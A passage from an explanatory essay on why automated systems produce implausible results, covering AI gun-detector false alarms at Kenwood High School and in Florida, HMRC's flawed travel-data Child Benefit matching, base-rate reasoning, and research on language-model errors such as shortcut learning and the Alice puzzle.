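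Some departments can't identify which reports began as machine drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each report and found more than 3,000 by searching for the words "Draft One".

In July 2025, California legislators were considering a bill that would require police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further and refused to accept any report that police had written with AI. Heber City chose a milder rule in April 2026, when its council approved a policy that lets city staff use AI if they disclose how, as KPCW (2026) reported. A defense lawyer can learn from a disclosure that software helped to write a report, but not which sentences to check against the recording.

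## A crisp packet and a clarinet taken for guns

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software monitoring the school's cameras had mistaken his bag of Doritos for a gun. A gun alert is useful only if people act on it within minutes, which leaves them little time to notice a mistake. By contrast, an officer can compare a draft report, such as the one about a frog, with the recording before signing it.

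The software, Gun Detect, comes from Omnilert, a security company in Virginia. When it flags a possible weapon, Omnilert's staff check the picture before the alert goes to the school district, as Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* The district's safety office then validates the alert and calls the police, or cancels it. Principals receive the same messages, but only for their information, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

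### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The times below come from the district's update and from a lawsuit that Allen and three teammates filed in November 2026. *Police drew guns on teens eating Doritos* (Winer, 2026) describes the lawsuit in detail. The lawsuit gives the students' version of events, and no court has ruled on it.

- 7:04 p.m.: The software flagged the bag in Allen's hand, with 90% confidence according to the lawsuit. Omnilert's reviewers confirmed the threat, and the alert went to five school district employees and ten police employees.
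- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two district safety officials and a police sergeant looked at the picture, saw a bag of crisps and cancelled the alert. A second text message announced the cancellation to everyone who had received the first.
- 7:17 to 7:19 p.m.: The principal opened the first message and sent a screenshot of Allen to the police officer assigned to the school, who contacted the local precinct. In a text to two officials at the district, she wrote that the alert system was working and that the student outside "looks like he's armed".
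- 7:21 p.m.: The police sent officers to a "report of a suspicious person with a weapon".
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived.

At least six police cars came, according to the lawsuit. Officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them for at least six minutes, searched them and found no weapon. Early reports, including Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025), mentioned only one student in handcuffs.

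Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. She had opened a video linked in the first message and paused it to zoom in on the student's hand. Doing this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", according to the inspector's report, which The Baltimore Banner quotes. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

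The lawsuit, however, alleges that the page she opened already showed the cancellation. Both accounts could be true, since a notice near the edge of a page can move off a phone's screen when someone zooms in on the middle.

Later messages could not update the principal's screenshot of the alert. The school's officer wrote back that the object "looks like a blue gun", and she replied, "Right, but maybe not." The description that police gave the responding officers did not include her doubt. By then, at least ten police employees had received the cancellation, according to the lawsuit, but the officers on their way to the school had not seen it.

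One of those officers muttered "stupid AI cameras" as he left. The software made the first mistake, but people had corrected it 17 minutes before the police arrived.

The inspector recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector also called for training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. Omnilert training supposedly took place before the system went live, but investigators received no attendance records to confirm it. The district accepted the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators that November, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

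Training still relies on every recipient to remember the procedure under stress. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose entering cancellations into the police dispatch system automatically and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This could have stopped the response at Kenwood even though the principal missed the message, but only if the dispatcher had known that the report of "a suspicious person" began with an Omnilert alert.

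### What the detector sees

The software searches each still picture, or frame, from a camera for people and the objects around them. Developers train such detectors on many sample pictures, including people holding guns. A typical detector scores how closely the shape and shading of each part of a new frame resemble the guns in those samples, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

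The object may fill only a small part of the frame and be partly hidden by a hand. The superintendent of an Ohio school district that used ZeroEyes, a rival system, said in WYSU's *Can AI make Northeast Ohio schools safer from gun violence?* (2024) that the system needs only a third of a gun to be visible. This helps it find partly hidden guns, but it also leaves less detail to distinguish a gun from a phone or a crisp packet, just as the Xerox machines had fewer pixels to distinguish a 6 from an 8 when they scanned small print.

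Accounts of what set off the alert at Kenwood differ. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the light on the bag and other problems with the picture. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon* quotes Allen's own description, "two hands and one finger out".

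The two explanations may not conflict, because Matthews reports that the inspector also mentioned the object's reflective properties. But the difference matters for how often such errors occur, because an odd reflection on a foil bag should be rare, while people hold phones and wallets near their pockets all day.

The inspector found no evidence of racial bias, noting that the software does not consider race or gender and "focuses solely on the moving object". Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather was not persuaded. The inspector's reason is not conclusive, because a detector given no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if it works badly on dark skin in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about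 white students, which nobody can determine by examining the software.

Looking only at the object also leaves out the facts that made a gun unlikely at Kenwood. Football practice had ended about half an hour earlier, the coach had handed out Doritos, and four teammates were eating them while they waited for a ride. Anyone nearby could have seen this, but a reviewer looking at one picture could not be expected to know it.

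### The clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, reviewers at ZeroEyes looked at a picture from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and sent the police an alert describing a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms.

While he searched, dispatchers told him that a closer look suggested the object was a musical instrument. He found a student with a clarinet among the children hiding in the band room, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The boy had dressed for a themed dress-up day as a military character from the Christmas film *Red One*. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* adds that the student was wearing a tactical vest.

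ZeroEyes hires former soldiers and police officers to review alerts, and its co-founder Sam Alaimo calls them "very good at identifying guns". But a reviewer who knows guns well may not know that a school is holding a dress-up day. Someone at the school could have told the reviewer. A costume would then have seemed much more likely, though the reviewer could not have ruled out a real attacker who had chosen that day.

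At Kenwood, safety staff recognised the mistake within two minutes, but their correction never reached the officers. In Florida, the company's reviewers accepted the picture as showing a gun, and the officer learned of the mistake only during his search.

Neither case fully supports the idea that people easily notice such errors. Omnilert's reviewers, the principal and the school's police officer all saw the picture of Allen and took the threat seriously, while three other people saw a bag of crisps. A blurred picture that arrives with a warning about a gun is much harder to judge than the bag itself.

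### Why nearly every alert is false

Guns are so rare in schools that even an excellent detector would be wrong almost every time it flagged something. The numbers in this example are invented. In one year, a district's cameras record people holding 10 million objects, and 10 of them are guns. The detector flags 95% of the guns and only 0.1% of the harmless objects:

- Guns flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
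- Harmless objects flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flagged objects that are guns: 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

In a test with 1,000 guns and 1,000 harmless objects, the same detector would flag 950 guns and one harmless object, so 99.9% of its alerts would be correct. The result differs only because guns are more common among the objects it examines.

The 90% confidence in the Kenwood alert is hard to interpret. The students' lawyers describe it as a 90% probability of a gun. If the figure is based on sample pictures in which guns were common, the probability would be far lower at a real school, where guns are rare.

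Human review removes false alerts but can still leave far more of them than real ones. Suppose that people look at every flagged picture in the example, reject 96% of the harmless objects and keep all the guns. They would forward about 400 false alerts and 9.5 real ones, so only about 2.3% of the forwarded alerts would show a gun. This assumes that reviewers never overlook a gun, which is generous, since people often miss things they rarely see.

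The 96% comes from Baltimore County, where the inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out that share of the objects its software had flagged. Of the alerts the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags required such a call (0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004).

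The lawsuit cites the inspector's report as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if 99% had been false, that alone would not prove the detector was poor, as the invented example shows.

The inspector's figures do not show that the detector was accurate either. They come from outside the company, but they cover only what happened to alerts. Measuring accuracy would require knowing how many guns passed a camera without an alert, and the district's records cannot include a gun that nobody noticed. A test in which actors carry guns and harmless objects past school cameras could provide an estimate. ZeroEyes's claim to have detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years is also weak evidence of reliability without the number of false alarms and missed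 guns.

### How doubtful a case should be before the police come

Companies defend false alarms by comparing them with the risk of missing a real gun. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Alaimo told The Washington Post about the clarinet. He said that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert even "if you have a fraction of a doubt". A mother at the school agreed. She told WKMG News 6 that ZeroEyes had done its job and that "it wasn't a child in street clothes".

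The argument is easier to assess as a calculation. Let p be the probability that a flagged object is a gun, M the cost of ignoring a real gun and F the cost of responding to a harmless object. Ignoring the alert costs p × M on average, and responding costs (1 − p) × F. Responding is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is far worse, it drops close to zero. The table uses invented costs, with a missed gun at 10,000 units:

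| Response | Cost of a false alarm, F | Respond if the probability of a gun exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks at the picture | 1 | 0.01% |
| Armed police come, with little risk to students | 100 | 1% |
| Armed police come, with a serious risk to students | 1,000 | 9.1% |

In the earlier example, a flagged object had about a 0.1% chance of being a gun. That is ten times the threshold for human review, so the software should send the picture to a reviewer. After review, the chance was 2.3%, which justifies sending the police if F is 100 but not if F is 1,000.

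Alaimo's "fraction of a doubt" can therefore be a sensible standard, depending on how much harm an armed response might do. The critics argue that companies underestimate this harm. Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, warned of the danger when armed police enter a school looking for a shooter. A frightened teenager might well run from them. At Kenwood, as Simpson (2026) recounts in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, an officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

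Klinger also mentioned "alarm fatigue", in which people start to ignore alerts after receiving many false ones. The formula leaves this out because it treats each alert separately. If frequent false alarms make staff slower to respond to a real gun, a very low threshold can increase the harm it is supposed to prevent.

Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, doubts that human review offers much protection. He told The Washington Post that a reviewer who sees that a computer has flagged a gun, and knows that seconds may matter, "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Omnilert's reviewers discard most of what its software flags, so this cannot be true of every picture. It is more plausible for unclear pictures like the clarinet, where the reviewer's judgment matters most.

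The table suggests that a district can use different thresholds for different steps. It can let the software send many doubtful pictures to reviewers, where mistakes do little harm, and require stronger evidence before calling armed police. Baltimore County's procedure was meant to work this way, but the principal's screenshot bypassed the requirement for stronger evidence.

### Later incidents and a missed gun

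According to the AI Incident Database, the same system raised another false alarm in November 2025 at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, and staff moved students to another location. A year later, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a different detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school was helping the start-up CurvePoint train that system, Wi-AI, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The product was unfinished, so its errors may not be typical of detectors already on sale.

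The four Kenwood students want damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

In May 2026, an injured student from Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert over the opposite error. A 17-year-old had shot and killed a classmate there in January 2025, and the lawsuit alleges that the system was running but failed to detect his handgun before he fired. The Washington Post, citing CNN, says that he was too far from the cameras. The student argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much its software depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible.

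A lower threshold helps only when the picture contains some sign of a gun. If the cameras at Antioch were too far away to show the gun, more sensitive software would have raised more false alarms at the school without detecting it.

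## The British families recorded as having emigrated

In May 2025, a woman from Belfast flew to Italy for a short holiday and came home through Dublin Airport. That October, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped her Child Benefit, explaining in a letter that "we have no record of your return". Nobody checks passports on the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so her return had left no record. HMRC took the gap in its flight data as a sign that she had emigrated.

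*HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025), the first report of the problem by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, calls her Maria. She had a full-time job, and her son, who had not gone to Italy, had 98% attendance at school. HMRC collects the tax on her wages, so it already held evidence that she lived and worked in Northern Ireland. It still asked her for a 12-page form, three months of bank statements, a letter from the school and hospital records.

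By the end of October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants in this way. About three in five turned out to be entitled to the money.

### How HMRC matched the records

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the United Kingdom. Most of them never have to reconfirm a claim until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad with a baby and doesn't tell HMRC could go on receiving payments for years. To find such families, HMRC turned to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, which holds the passenger details that airlines send before each flight. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the body that audits public spending for Parliament, describes the steps:

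1. HMRC sent the Home Office each claimant's name, date of birth, address and National Insurance number.
2. The Home Office looked for the same people in its passenger data.
3. It sent back those who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer.
4. HMRC removed some of them, such as people who had died and government employees posted abroad.
5. For the rest, HMRC stopped the payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence.

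The system matched records using a rule, not a trained model. Like the gym's computer that found no exit swipe, it treated anyone with an outward journey and no recorded return as still away. That rule is sound only if every return leaves a record. It relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from a database is false. A library can safely assume that a book with no recorded return is still on loan if staff scan every returned book, but not if some readers put books straight back on the shelves.

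Travellers can break HMRC's rule in several ordinary ways:

- They fly out and come back by ferry, by Channel Tunnel train or across the Irish border. The matching used only flights.
- They live in Northern Ireland and fly home from England to Dublin. Mark Toal, a health worker in Belfast, did this with his family after a holiday in England in 2022, and the flight home looked like a departure from the country.
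- They never leave. Airlines send the details before departure, so the data include people who booked and didn't fly. One family stayed behind because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.
- They fly both ways, but the return is missing from the data or attached to the wrong person.

Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna in 2023 and returned to Heathrow five days later. Two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, he pointed out that he worked at Tesco, a British supermarket chain, "the kind of job that you can't really do working from Austria".

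An official who had only the record of Pilbrow's flight to Vienna could not see the mistake, because people do emigrate to Austria. It became obvious only in light of another fact about the family, like Pilbrow's job, and HMRC held such a fact for many of the people it suspected.

### The pilot and the rollout

HMRC understood that the travel data could not prove where someone lived, and the Home Office had advised it to treat a match as a reason to ask further questions. In a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff therefore searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages, for signs that each matched person had continued to work in the UK during or after the apparent absence. This took some judgment, since a pension can look like a wage and a company director can be paid in Britain while living elsewhere. The check removed 12% of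 the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

The rollout began in August 2025 without this check. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. An internal assessment had rated the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

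HMRC insists that it did not automate any decisions, because a member of staff suspended each payment. But staff could only correct a match by checking it against other information, and HMRC had taken away the most useful source.

Two other changes made matters worse for claimants. People who had travelled to most European countries now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched the previous five years of travel instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only later. Toal, for example, had to look for boarding passes from three years earlier.

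For the first seven weeks, HMRC opened only a few hundred enquiries a week. The weekly number then rose quickly, and by mid-October calls from claimants had made the problem clear. In the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened another 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month.

The National Audit Office compared the results of the two stages as they stood in April 2026. The last two rows follow from its figures:

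| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible claimants whose payments HMRC stopped | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Their share of settled suspensions | 39% | 61% |

The 527 people whom the check cleared in the pilot never lost a payment, but the equivalent group in the rollout had already lost payments by the time HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check in late October.

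### How many suspensions were wrong

In March 2026, HMRC reported that about 13,700 of the claimants had been eligible and 9,600 had not, an error rate of 59% (13,700 / 23,300), with 500 cases still open. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that the figures as of 27 July were about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible, an error rate of 61% (14,400 / 23,700).

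Before the rollout, HMRC predicted that its enquiries would affect less than 1% of eligible Child Benefit recipients. This was correct, since 14,400 families are about 0.2% of 6.9 million. But the prediction did not cover how often HMRC would be wrong when it stopped a payment. The pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the matching picked out 1,938 who were eligible, or about 1% of all the eligible people in the sample. That error rate would be respectable for many tests, but those 1,938 made up 46% of the matches because so few claimants had really left. Most gun alerts are false for the same reason.

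The 61% error rate is inexact. From late October, HMRC let claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and a few who had emigrated may have done so. The true rate would then be lower. On the other hand, HMRC ends the payments of people who don't answer its letters, and its published totals don't count them separately, so the 9,300 must include some who never replied. Most of them have probably left the country, but letters can get lost, so a missing reply, like a missing flight record, is weak evidence of emigration.

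Some of these decisions have already changed on appeal. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that HMRC first counted 2,600 ineligible people in the pilot. The National Audit Office later put the number at 2,245.

The early news reports were about Dublin, and the matching did work especially badly in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* gives that rate for the pilot in Northern Ireland, so HMRC had some warning. But those 744 make up only about 5% of all the eligible claimants who lost payments, so even a perfect record of journeys through Dublin would have left most of the errors in place.

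### What the employment check would have prevented

The dropped check explains only part of the failure. Based on the National Audit Office's figures, if HMRC had run the simpler check before stopping any payments, and it had cleared the same people, 5,327 of the 14,156 wrongly suspended claimants (38%) would have kept their money. The other 8,829 would still have lost it.

If the check had been kept, the error rate would have been about 49% (8,829 of the 17,839 remaining settled cases) instead of 61%. The rate in the pilot was 39%, so dropping the check accounts for roughly half of the increase between the two stages.

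The 38% is probably too low. HMRC applied the late check only to enquiries that were still open. By then it had cleared about 2,500 people in other ways, and some of them must have had jobs that the check would have found. If all of them did, the share rises to 55%. In January 2026, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said in a written answer to Parliament, *Child Benefit* (2026), that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared by the check from those cleared by their own evidence, so any such figure is approximate. An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because the late check was less strict than the pilot's and may have cleared a few people who had moved abroad but still had a British employer.

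The cause of the rest of the increase is less certain. HMRC attributes it to the telephone confirmations, which made it easier to prove eligibility. The five-year search could also have contributed, since a return record for a family that travels every summer has five chances to go missing instead of one. The search also picked up parents whose child was born after the supposed absence. However, HMRC said the share of claimants with a match was about the same in the pilot and the rollout. That share should have gone up if the longer search had added many false matches.

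The check covers only employees, so it would still have missed people who are self-employed or out of work. For example, it would not have helped HMRC tell that a self-employed taxi driver in Belfast had flown home through Dublin.

### Stopping the money before asking

Because HMRC suspended payments first, every wrong match led to a loss of income. HMRC did this in the pilot too, so 1,411 eligible claimants lost payments even though staff had checked their tax records. If HMRC had written first and stopped the money only when nobody replied, it could have spared nearly all of the 14,156 claimants in the rollout, including those the employment check would have missed. People who did not answer in time would still have lost payments, and there might have been a fair number of them, since one adviser told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive.

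HMRC had two reasons for acting first. It wanted to protect public money and, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, it expected that losing the money would prompt people to get in touch. Both are real advantages, but the first is small. A month's delay costs HMRC only one more month of payments to each ineligible family, and it can try to recover overpayments later. At the 2026-27 rates of £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one, a family with the average 1.7 children receives about £170 a month. That is about £1.6 million for 9,300 families, or less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. A warning that payments will stop in a month also gives people much the same reason to call.

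HMRC has to weigh this against the harm to eligible families. It repaid the money it had withheld, but James Willis, an engineer in Devon who had gone abroad for his sister's funeral, heard that he might wait ten weeks after sending his documents. Another family spent a whole day printing bank statements and arranging other documents. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

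The threshold for responding to a gun alert also applies here. Stopping payments at once is worthwhile if the money saved on ineligible families exceeds the harm to eligible ones. In the pilot there were about 1.6 ineligible families for each eligible one, so an immediate stop was justified if it did less than about £270 of harm to an eligible family (1.6 × £170). In the rollout there were only 0.65, so the limit fell to about £110. HMRC had taken the pilot's high success rate as support for suspending payments immediately, but it weakened that argument by removing the check.

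### The case for the scheme, and its relaunch

Most of this is a criticism of how HMRC used the matches, not of its decision to look for them. Before 2024 HMRC had no reliable way to find people who moved abroad without telling it, and it has ended payments to more than 9,000 claimants found in the rollout. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries uncovered an ineligible claim, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. HMRC expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent, while the government usually asks for at least £3. The obvious alternative, making all 6.9 million families prove every few years that they still live in Britain, would inconvenience far more people. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, criticised the rollout but said HMRC "should not be discouraged" from trying new methods.

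HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now checks employment records first and gives people at least a month to reply before it stops any payments. The travel data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC also leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic, and cases where the child was born after the absence. Claimants need to send two kinds of evidence instead of four, and can do so online.

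By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, so the matching still picked out more eligible people than ineligible ones, even with better data and the employment check. The ineligible share may rise as more cases close. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, because eligible claimants had answered quickly, but the final figure was 39%. The main difference for families is that after a wrong match they now usually have to complete a form and some paperwork instead of losing income.

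HMRC now runs the scheme as part of its ordinary work. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry, is examining what went wrong. In his September letter, Marks expected the savings to fall short of the £350 million that HMRC had forecast over five years. HMRC has proposed searching a longer period of travel to make up some of the difference. It promises not to investigate an absence that ended before the claim began, or to investigate the same absence twice. But a longer search will also find more old holidays with no recorded return, and few families keep the boarding passes that would show they came back.

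## Why systems tuned for accuracy let implausible results through

HMRC's matching rule stopped payments to thousands of families who had never moved abroad, yet it did what HMRC had predicted and affected fewer than 1% of eligible claimants. The chatbots, the scanners and the gun detector also did well by some measure that mattered to their makers. Each still produced results that conflicted with an everyday fact:

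| Case | What the makers wanted the system to do well | Everyday fact it lacked or did not use | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-wash question | Answer ordinary questions fluently | The car has to be at the car wash | A Mastodon user |
| Five-legged dog | Describe ordinary photographs | A particular dog can have an unusual number of legs | The researchers who altered the pictures |
| Xerox scanners | Store pages in small files | A large room has more floor area than a small one | David Kriesel and others at a company, when the bug was eight years old |
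| Frog report | Turn a recording into a readable report | Voices in a room can come from a film | Police who read the report |
| Crisp packet | Find guns in camera pictures | Teenagers eat snacks after football practice | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant, within two minutes |
| Child Benefit | Find claimants who had moved abroad | People can come home without leaving a flight record | The families who lost payments |

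No single cause explains all six.

### Rare cases hardly change an average score

Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows a dog with five legs. A program that always answers "four" is right 99.9% of the time. Another program counts the legs but miscounts in three pictures out of 1,000, so it scores 99.7%. Anyone who chooses by average accuracy will pick the first program, even though it ignores the picture.

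Training also favors the usual answer, because it adjusts a model's numbers to reduce the average error. It keeps a change that helps with the five-legged dog only if the change does almost no harm on the other 999 pictures. Developers can counter this by giving rare cases more weight. If the five-legged dog counted as much as all the other dogs together, the program that always answers "four" would score only 50%. But developers have to know which rare cases matter, and few people testing a report-writing program would think of a Disney film.

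Scoring systems on their average accuracy explains much of the dog error, and probably the car wash error too, since walking is good advice for most errands 50 metres away. It also helps explain how errors get through testing, because one wrong digit hardly changes a scanned page's accuracy score. It doesn't explain why the Xerox software swapped digits, since nobody had trained that software on examples.

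The false alarm over a crisp packet at Kenwood High School doesn't fit this explanation at all. If ten of the 10 million objects on a district's cameras are guns, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9999% of the time, but no school would buy it. Companies deliberately give up some average accuracy and accept many false alarms, like the one at Kenwood, because missing a gun is so much worse.

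### When the usual answer outweighs the evidence

A system can also reach a wrong answer by combining its expectations and its evidence correctly. As with the blue banana, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before looking by the strength of the evidence. Say that the odds of five legs against four are 1 to 1,000 before anyone looks at the picture. The picture is blurred, but it is 50 times as likely to come from a five-legged dog as from a four-legged one. The new odds are

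(1 / 1,000) × 50 = 1 / 20

or a probability of about 4.8% (1/21). The picture strongly suggests five legs, and "four" is still the better answer. Only evidence stronger than 1,000 to 1 would change that. A sharp photograph gives a person who counts carefully far more than this, so the calculation excuses a wrong answer about a blur but not about a clear picture.

A test of the small model LLaVA-OneVision shows how much the best answer depends on the starting odds. A classifier that read the model's internal numbers distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. If it was equally good at recognising both, each of its results was evidence of about 20 to 1 (0.953 / 0.047). That would not be enough to justify answering "five" for ordinary photographs, where five-legged mammals are very rare. But about half of the animals in the test had five legs, so the same evidence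 should have been enough there. The model still answered "four" for nearly all of them, as if five-legged animals were just as rare in the test.

The car-wash results fit the same rule. Li and colleagues measured a roughly constant shift on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to dividing the odds of walking by a roughly constant number. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the odds of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and about 130 to 1 for the car wash, so the purpose of the trip shifted the odds towards driving by a factor of about 33. That purpose should have been conclusive evidence for driving, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

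Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this idea into a theory. A prompt contains several cues, and each cue suggests a task. "50 metres" suggests choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" suggests getting the car there. The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the pairs:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(cue, task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, cue, task)

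In the simplest version, the weights depend only on how often each pair occurred in the training text. If advice to walk short distances was 100 times as common as advice to bring the car, and each pair supports its own answer equally strongly, the model will rate "walk" about 100 times as likely as "drive".

That version assumes that the rest of the prompt does not affect the balance between the cues, which conflicts with the shift that Li and colleagues measured. But the theory doesn't need this assumption, because Hu and colleagues show that the common pair still wins if the difference in frequency is larger than the factor by which the prompt can change the weights. A factor of 33 against a preference of 4,400 to 1 meets this condition. The theory also predicts that a model will do better once it has often seen the two cues together, which may be why the original car-wash question became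 easier after thousands of people had discussed it.

The evidence for frequency as the cause is weaker. Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous, the opposite of what one would expect if frequency caused the errors. GPT-5.2, with a high level of reasoning, was wrong in 8.2% of those questions and in 13.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that the errors depend on how strongly a name is linked to a particular award or institution. They could not check this because they had no access to the companies' training data.

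The gun detector and HMRC's rule erred in the other direction because they gave too much weight to their evidence. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, about one in 90 claimants in the sample were ineligible. The matching also picked out about 1% of the eligible claimants, so a match multiplied the odds that someone was ineligible by at most about 100, making them only slightly better than even. That is a good reason to ask a claimant questions, but it doesn't prove that they have emigrated.

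Stronger expectations would have helped prevent the scanner and frog errors too. The Xerox software had no expectations about floor areas. The language model that wrote the frog report had certainly learned that officers don't turn into frogs, but it had to follow the transcript.

### Shortcuts that an ordinary test cannot reveal

Bayes' rule describes how much weight a system gives its evidence, but the system may be using the wrong evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. For example, an image recogniser may identify cows in pastures but miss a cow on a beach, because it was relying on the grass.

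In a more serious example, a program detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, recognising the hospital was enough to make reasonably good predictions without much information about the lungs.

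Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on new pictures with the same arrangement can't reveal which rule it uses. The network had learned position. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

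Developers commonly split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. Any shortcut in the training examples is then also in the test examples, and a larger collection does not help if it still shows cows on grass. The altered dog pictures and the gift-card version of the car-wash question avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the car-wash question by hiding, replacing or contradicting parts of it. When they did this to the distance, all seven models moved towards driving. Doing the same to the purpose of the trip had smaller effects, which were not always in the same direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement wording, so Li and colleagues treat the result as a rough indication.

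### The "Alice in Wonderland" problem

Changing only the numbers in a question can also expose a fragile method. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a short family puzzle: given the number of brothers and sisters Alice has, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and two sisters, her brother has three sisters.

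The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and asked every model each version at least 30 times with each style of prompt. Most models were right less than 40% of the time, and several never were. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 58.9%. GPT-4 averaged 48.0%, but it was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another, even though both require the same reasoning. Someone who tried only one set of numbers could have concluded either that GPT-4 could reliably solve the puzzle or that it couldn't solve it at all.

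To check whether the models failed because they could not add or did not understand families, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same opening and asked easier questions, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has or how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls equals the answer to the original puzzle. Models that had almost always failed the puzzle did well on these questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could do each step but didn't reliably work out that the puzzle required those steps.

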